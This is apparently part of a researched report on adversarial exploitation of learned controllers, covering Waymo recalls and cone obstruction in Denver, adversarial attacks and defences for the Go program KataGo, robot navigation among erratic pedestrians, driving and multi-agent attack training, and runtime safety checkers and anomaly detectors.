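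On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November without a collision or injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones a few days later. At the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy was still to stay off freeways.

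The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall by 6 November. Claims Journal does not describe either recall as a response to the traffic break.

If the cars obeyed hand signals and flashing lights more reliably, they would be safer around real officers, but they could also be easier for an impostor to stop or misdirect. Hogan asks what a robotaxi would do if someone who wasn't a police officer waved it through a red light. Making the car verify who is signalling might help, but it would take time, and a real officer may need the car to stop at once.

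### Deliberate blocking in Denver

A man in Denver was using traffic cones to trap Waymo's robotaxis, although cones had failed to keep the company's cars out of closed lanes. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he pulls his Toyota in front of a robotaxi, puts cones around it and throws eggs. According to Stumpf, the police link him to about 30 incidents since Waymo opened its Denver service in September.

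This is deliberate obstruction, but only the cones exploit the robotaxi's caution. Any driver would stop for a vehicle that pulled in front, as his Toyota did, and PlanFuzz would reject such a test for that reason. Any fault in the robotaxi's behaviour begins after the Toyota leaves. A human driver could drive round a stray cone or get out and move it, whereas a robotaxi with no one at the wheel may have to wait for help. The time each robotaxi stayed put after the Toyota had gone would be a better measure of its weakness than the number of attacks.

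His motive is unknown. The Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor, so some people have speculated that he has a grudge. It is also unclear whether he has committed a crime. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, while the city was still looking for a legal way to stop him.

Earlier protesters immobilised robotaxis by blocking their cameras with cones. This takes no technical skill, but it interferes with a sensor, unlike putting a cone on the road that the car detects correctly. Other people have slashed robotaxis' tyres or set the cars on fire, which are property crimes that would disable a car with any kind of driver.

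Robotaxis also block roads when no one interferes with them. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before calling the police. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymos added to heavy holiday traffic in San Francisco on 4 July. Neither case involved a known attacker. No one reported an adversary trained by machine learning in any of these incidents, including those in Denver, and the man with the cones did not need one.

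### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is a strong reason to value the cars' driving as a whole, and a reason not to make them bolder just to thwart people who stop them with cones.

The injury figure doesn't measure how well the cars resist deliberate exploitation. It leaves out most obstruction, because a car stuck between two boxes for half an hour has injured nobody. None of the closed-lane incidents had injured anyone either, though they were serious enough to get the cars banned from freeways.

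Even a weakness that does cause injuries can disappear in the average, as the invented robot's bad corner did. Suppose a certain manoeuvre by another driver makes the car crash and injure someone half the time, and suppose it happens by chance once in 100 million miles. The expected number of such crashes in the whole record is

$$\frac{270}{100} \times 0.5 = 1.35.$$

One or two crashes would hardly change the 82%. But a driver who discovered the manoeuvre could repeat it every day.

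## What protects a controller, and what has failed

How far a defence can be trusted depends on which agents it was tested against. The easiest test uses ordinary partners, meaning people, robots or drivers that may behave differently from those in training but aren't trying to cause a failure. A harder test uses a known adversary, one that the developers used in training or could have produced with the same method. The hardest uses a fresh adversary, one trained against the controller after its developers have frozen it.

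When a defence passes an easy test, that is only weak evidence that it will pass a harder one. The retrained humanoid runner usually beat the adversary it had practised against, then lost to a new one. PATROL, the defence for StarCraft teams, did much worse once researchers retrained the attack. The warehouse robots trained with strategic risk aversion were tested only with ordinary partners. It is unclear whether the loading robots that practised with a more mobile human were tested against familiar adversaries or new ones.

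A robot that works behind locked doors among trusted staff may only need to cope with people who aren't trying to exploit it. A robotaxi also needs to withstand deliberate exploitation, because anyone on the street can experiment on it.

### Three defences for a Go program

The most thorough tests with fresh adversaries come from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

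An earlier adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its predicted chance of winning stays high until long after it has lost. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

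Go should be an easy place to build a defence. The adversary can only make legal moves, the program is far stronger than any human on average, and a player doesn't have to give up skill to become harder to exploit. Human novices can quickly learn to deal with the ring. The researchers examined three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
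- **Repeated adversarial training.** In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
- **A different network.** KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it might have learned a local rule for judging a group's safety that fails for large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search it played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

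Both kinds of adversarial training worked against known adversaries. The version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original adversary, and the version given nine rounds of training lost only a few percent of its games against adversaries it had already faced. The table shows the results against new adversaries.

| Defence | Fresh adversary's method | Defended program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
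|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Provoking a pointless sacrifice | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, continuing from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
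| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the defended program searched eight times as much. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more search also cut the 65% win rate in the second row to 27%. But the adversary that continued from the ninth round still won 42% of its games when its victim used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as much search as KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training its victim, compared with less than 5% for the separately trained adversary.

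### Why new attacks kept working

The defended programs learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous. New adversaries beat them by changing the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two latest attacks to the training data. The researchers then trained the adversary that built a larger ring, and it beat KataGo's May version.

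Defending against any one fixed adversary took little computation, so training against enough different ones might eventually work. But different adversaries are hard to produce. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, yet all of them used some form of ring.

The pointless sacrifice exploits a different weakness, involving Go's "superko" rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* looked at the network's raw outputs and found that they didn't account for the rule there. The rule changes the correct move in far fewer than one position in a thousand, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so ordinary training did almost nothing to teach KataGo the exception.

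The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The researchers suspect self-play, which also left weaknesses in the humanoids, but they haven't shown that it is the cause. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

Later work doesn't overturn these results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original adversary's chance of success from 70% to 24%. The test used a known adversary and was based on 24 games that the earlier researchers had supplied. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could still beat the best programs by deliberately playing clumsily, even after giving the program a nine-stone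 head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is anecdotal, but it fits the experiments.

### From a Go board to a robot

The win rates themselves don't carry over to robots. The Go adversaries could play as many games as they needed and run the victim's network on any position, which an attacker could rarely do with somebody else's robot. KataGo also has to keep playing, whereas a robot can often back away from a person who behaves strangely. Finally, a short calculation can show whether a robot still has room to stop, but no check that simple can show whether a large group of stones is safe.

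In other ways, robots are harder to protect. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, but a person can move in countless ways, and the robot must use imperfect sensors to work out what the person is doing. Caution also slows a robot down.

The lesson about testing does carry over. A program with superhuman skill, trained specifically against one weakness, still lost to new versions of the same attack that took few resources to develop. So when a far less skilled robot succeeds against a known adversary, its developers can't infer that it would withstand a new one. None of the robot, driving and team defences described next was tested against a new adversary.

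### Practice with erratic pedestrians

Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, tried to prepare a robot for people who walk differently from the pedestrians in its training. They started with SARL, an existing navigation policy trained among simulated pedestrians who follow a standard collision-avoidance rule, then made three changes.

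The first was to the pedestrians. Each one received a random level of unpredictability $\rho$ and moved with velocity

$$a = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,a_{\text{random}},$$

where $a_{\text{rule}}$ is what the standard rule prescribes and $a_{\text{random}}$ is random movement. Training began with $\rho = 0$ for everyone, and the researchers raised the maximum in steps to 0.5. They also added a small network that estimates each pedestrian's $\rho$ from their past movements. Finally, they penalised the robot for coming within $0.2 + \rho$ metres of anyone, so it had to keep 0.2 metres from a perfectly regular walker and 0.7 metres from one with $\rho = 0.5$.

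The main test had 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed a mixture of three walking rules. Some walked straight ahead without avoiding anyone. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Version of the policy | Collisions | Scenes with a collision | Scenes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 153 | 26% | 0% |
| Erratic pedestrians in training | 39 | 13% | 2% |
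| Estimate of unpredictability | 84 | 20% | 5% |
| Extra distance from unpredictable people | 28 | 11% | 2% |

Across all 100 scenes, the total number of collisions fell by 82%, from 153 to 28. The share of scenes with at least one collision fell less, by 58%, because the original policy often hit several people in the same scene. In the hardest tenth of scenes, the share of time the robot spent in people's personal space fell from 48% to 31%.

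Most of the fall in collisions came from training the robot with erratic pedestrians. Adding an estimate of each person's unpredictability made the robot perform worse until the reward also covered how it should respond to that estimate. In a separate test, the robot often ran out of time when it kept a larger fixed distance from everyone, so it helped to keep extra distance only from unpredictable people.

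These pedestrians were unfamiliar to the robot, but none was trying to make it fail. An adversary could exploit the robot's new caution by walking erratically in a corridor. Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a greater distance works less well in tight spaces.

### Driving against chosen attackers

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) retrained a driving policy on traffic that attacking cars had made dangerous. It used recorded traffic scenes in a simulator, 385 for training and 100 for testing. A language model wrote a short program to choose which nearby cars should attack, then revised it based on how often the chosen cars caused crashes. For each attacking car, a traffic model proposed plausible paths, and the system selected the one most likely to lead to a collision with the policy's car. The system kept updating these paths as the policy learned.

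The table shows average crash rates for policies trained only on the original recordings and for policies also trained against two attackers per scene. Each average comes from three training runs.

| Test traffic | Recordings only | With two attackers added |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 22.6% | 8.8% |
| One attacker | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Two attackers | 45.1% | 23.8% |

The test scenes were new, and the system aimed the attackers' paths at the policy under test, but it chose the attackers and their paths the same way as in training. The test is therefore demanding, but it covers only a known adversary. A new adversary trained by trial and error against the retrained policy might find a manoeuvre that the path selector never proposes.

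Retraining may mostly have improved the policy's driving in general. The original policy crashed in more than a fifth of scenes without any attacker, and retraining reduced crashes most in those scenes, by 61%, compared with 47% against two attackers. Mei and colleagues also didn't check how many of the remaining crashes a competent driver could have avoided.

### Teams that lose contact with one another

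A cooperating team can fail because its members rely too heavily on one another. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams while disrupting that reliance. They randomly split the team into two groups at the start of each training episode and hide the parts of each agent's observation that depend most on what the other group does. They also sometimes replace some agents' actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to the other group's actions, and they do this more often as the team improves.

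The table shows how often a team of eight marines beat eight enemies in StarCraft II. The comparison team had trained against the "Wolfpack" attack, which overrides one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that respond to it.

| Training | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One marine disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Wolfpack attack | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
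| Interaction-breaking attack | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

Training against Wolfpack also helped against several other attacks. For example, it raised the team's win rate under random disturbances from 83% to 92%. But it gave little protection against the interaction-breaking attack or a disabled marine. Interaction-breaking training helped in all of these cases, including against Wolfpack, which the team had not faced before. The disabled marine is the most relevant case for robots, because robots break down. The remaining marines learned to take over a weakened teammate's position, but when one of only three marines was missing, the trained team won just 25% of its battles.

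In a food-gathering game with ten agents, the same training raised success under the interaction-breaking attack from 56% to 95%. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test robots, and their attacks hide observations and override actions, which a badly behaved robot in a real team couldn't do to its neighbours. They tested the trained team only against known types of attack, generated with new random seeds. The disabled marine was faulty rather than hostile, so it belongs with the ordinary partners. Nobody trained a new adversary to mislead the finished team through its movements, as the swarm robot did.

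### A checker that can overrule the policy

All these defences try to make the learned policy respond better. A runtime safety layer is designed for cases where the policy still selects a bad action. It is a separate program, usually simple and not learned, that checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the action could lead to a collision, the layer replaces it with a safer one, such as braking.

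Consider a wheeled robot whose policy wants to drive at speed $v$ towards a person $d$ metres away. Up to $t$ seconds pass before the brakes act, including the wait for the next check, and the robot then slows at a rate $b$. The person can move at up to $u$ metres per second, and $m$ is a margin for measurement errors. The checker allows the speed only if

$$d \;\ge\; vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right) + m.$$

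The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops. The third is the distance the person could cover in the same time. Suppose the policy asks for 1.5 metres per second, the delay is 0.3 seconds, the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, the person can walk at 1.6 metres per second, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The robot then needs

$$0.45 + 0.75 + 2.08 + 0.2 = 3.48 \text{ metres}.$$

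As the person gets closer, the checker lowers the speed limit.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 3.48 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.29 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.68 m or less | 0 |

If the assumptions hold, a person may still walk into the robot, but it will have stopped before they touch. This is true whichever way the person walks, so it covers a new adversary, however well trained, as well as a careless passer-by, provided they stay within the assumed speed. None of the learned defences offers a comparable guarantee. For example, Pohland and colleagues cite earlier robots that used a similar idea. They learned to avoid "danger zones", which cover everywhere a pedestrian could plausibly be next, but a robot trained this way may still enter one.

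The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. If someone runs at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 6.6 metres of clear space instead of 3.48. A wet floor can weaken the brakes. The sensors must also detect the person in time, which they can't do if the person steps out from behind a shelf a metre away. The robot therefore has to slow down at blind corners even when nobody is visible. The simulated worker who found a gap between a delivery robot's scanner fields exploited this kind of assumption.

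Stopping must also be safe, as it usually is for a wheeled robot on a level floor. A humanoid in mid-stride would fall if its motors stopped, so its safety layer would need a reliable way to keep its balance.

A self-driving car that allowed for every possible movement by other cars could never pass oncoming traffic. An oncoming car two metres to the side could swerve across that gap in about a second, while a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs more than three seconds to stop. Developers therefore have to assume that other drivers will mostly stay in their lanes and brake within certain limits. If a hostile driver breaks those assumptions, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

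The layer also does not guarantee that the robot will finish its task. A person who stands half a metre in front of it can hold it there all day without making it break the safety rule. The layer would not have helped the loading robot, which was already standing still, or the swarm robot that followed the wrong partner without hitting anything. For these failures, the robot needs another mechanism, such as a time limit after which it takes another route or calls a person.

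### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

A controller could also raise an alarm when another agent does something unlike anything in the controller's training. It can look for unusual activity inside its own network, as in the humanoid experiments, or compare the agent's movements with a model of normal behaviour. *Stranger Danger!* takes the second approach, using a network that estimates each pedestrian's unpredictability.

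Pohland and colleagues tried their policy on a small physical robot. The robot identified people who stood still or stopped suddenly as unpredictable and kept farther away from them. This was useful, but standing still is normal, and it was unfamiliar only because the simulated pedestrians in training had always kept moving. This kind of detection picks up gaps in the robot's training, not bad intentions. It could also miss an adversary that walks normally to a place where the robot happens to fail.

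The policy's own confidence is not a reliable alarm either. KataGo remained sure of winning long after its ring was lost.

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a robot has 1,000 encounters with people a day, one in 10,000 encounters is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary encounters. Over ten days, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine.

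Ten false alarms a day matter little if the robot responds only by moving half a metre farther away, but they matter a great deal if each one stops a production line. Stopping also gives anyone trying to obstruct the robot what they want. Pohland and colleagues describe an earlier system that switched to a slower policy whenever anyone nearby behaved unpredictably. Their own robot gives extra room only to the unpredictable person, so one odd pedestrian delays it less.

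Another possible response is to switch to a policy with different weaknesses. The humanoid runner is a good candidate, because its masked version almost always beat the adversary but did badly against a normal blocker. Suppose a detector identified the opponent at the start of each episode and was right 95% of the time. The adversary would then win

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 86\% \approx 5\%$$

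of episodes instead of 86%, while a normal blocker would win about 49% instead of 47%. Nobody has reported trying this. A fresh adversary might defeat it by lying down until the runner switched, then getting up to block it. And a robot that works among people can't safely ignore someone just because they are behaving strangely.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. A humanoid can fall within a second, whereas a delivery robot that someone keeps blocking has minutes to respond. For slow or repeated attacks, a fleet's operator could look for patterns across incidents, such as several robots failing near the same vehicle or after the same manoeuvre. Ten such failures are much harder to attribute to chance than one.

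*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests going further and updating the victim while the adversary is still learning to exploit it, so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target. But if a controller keeps learning from what happens around it, an attacker could influence what it learns, and its developers would have to test each new version.
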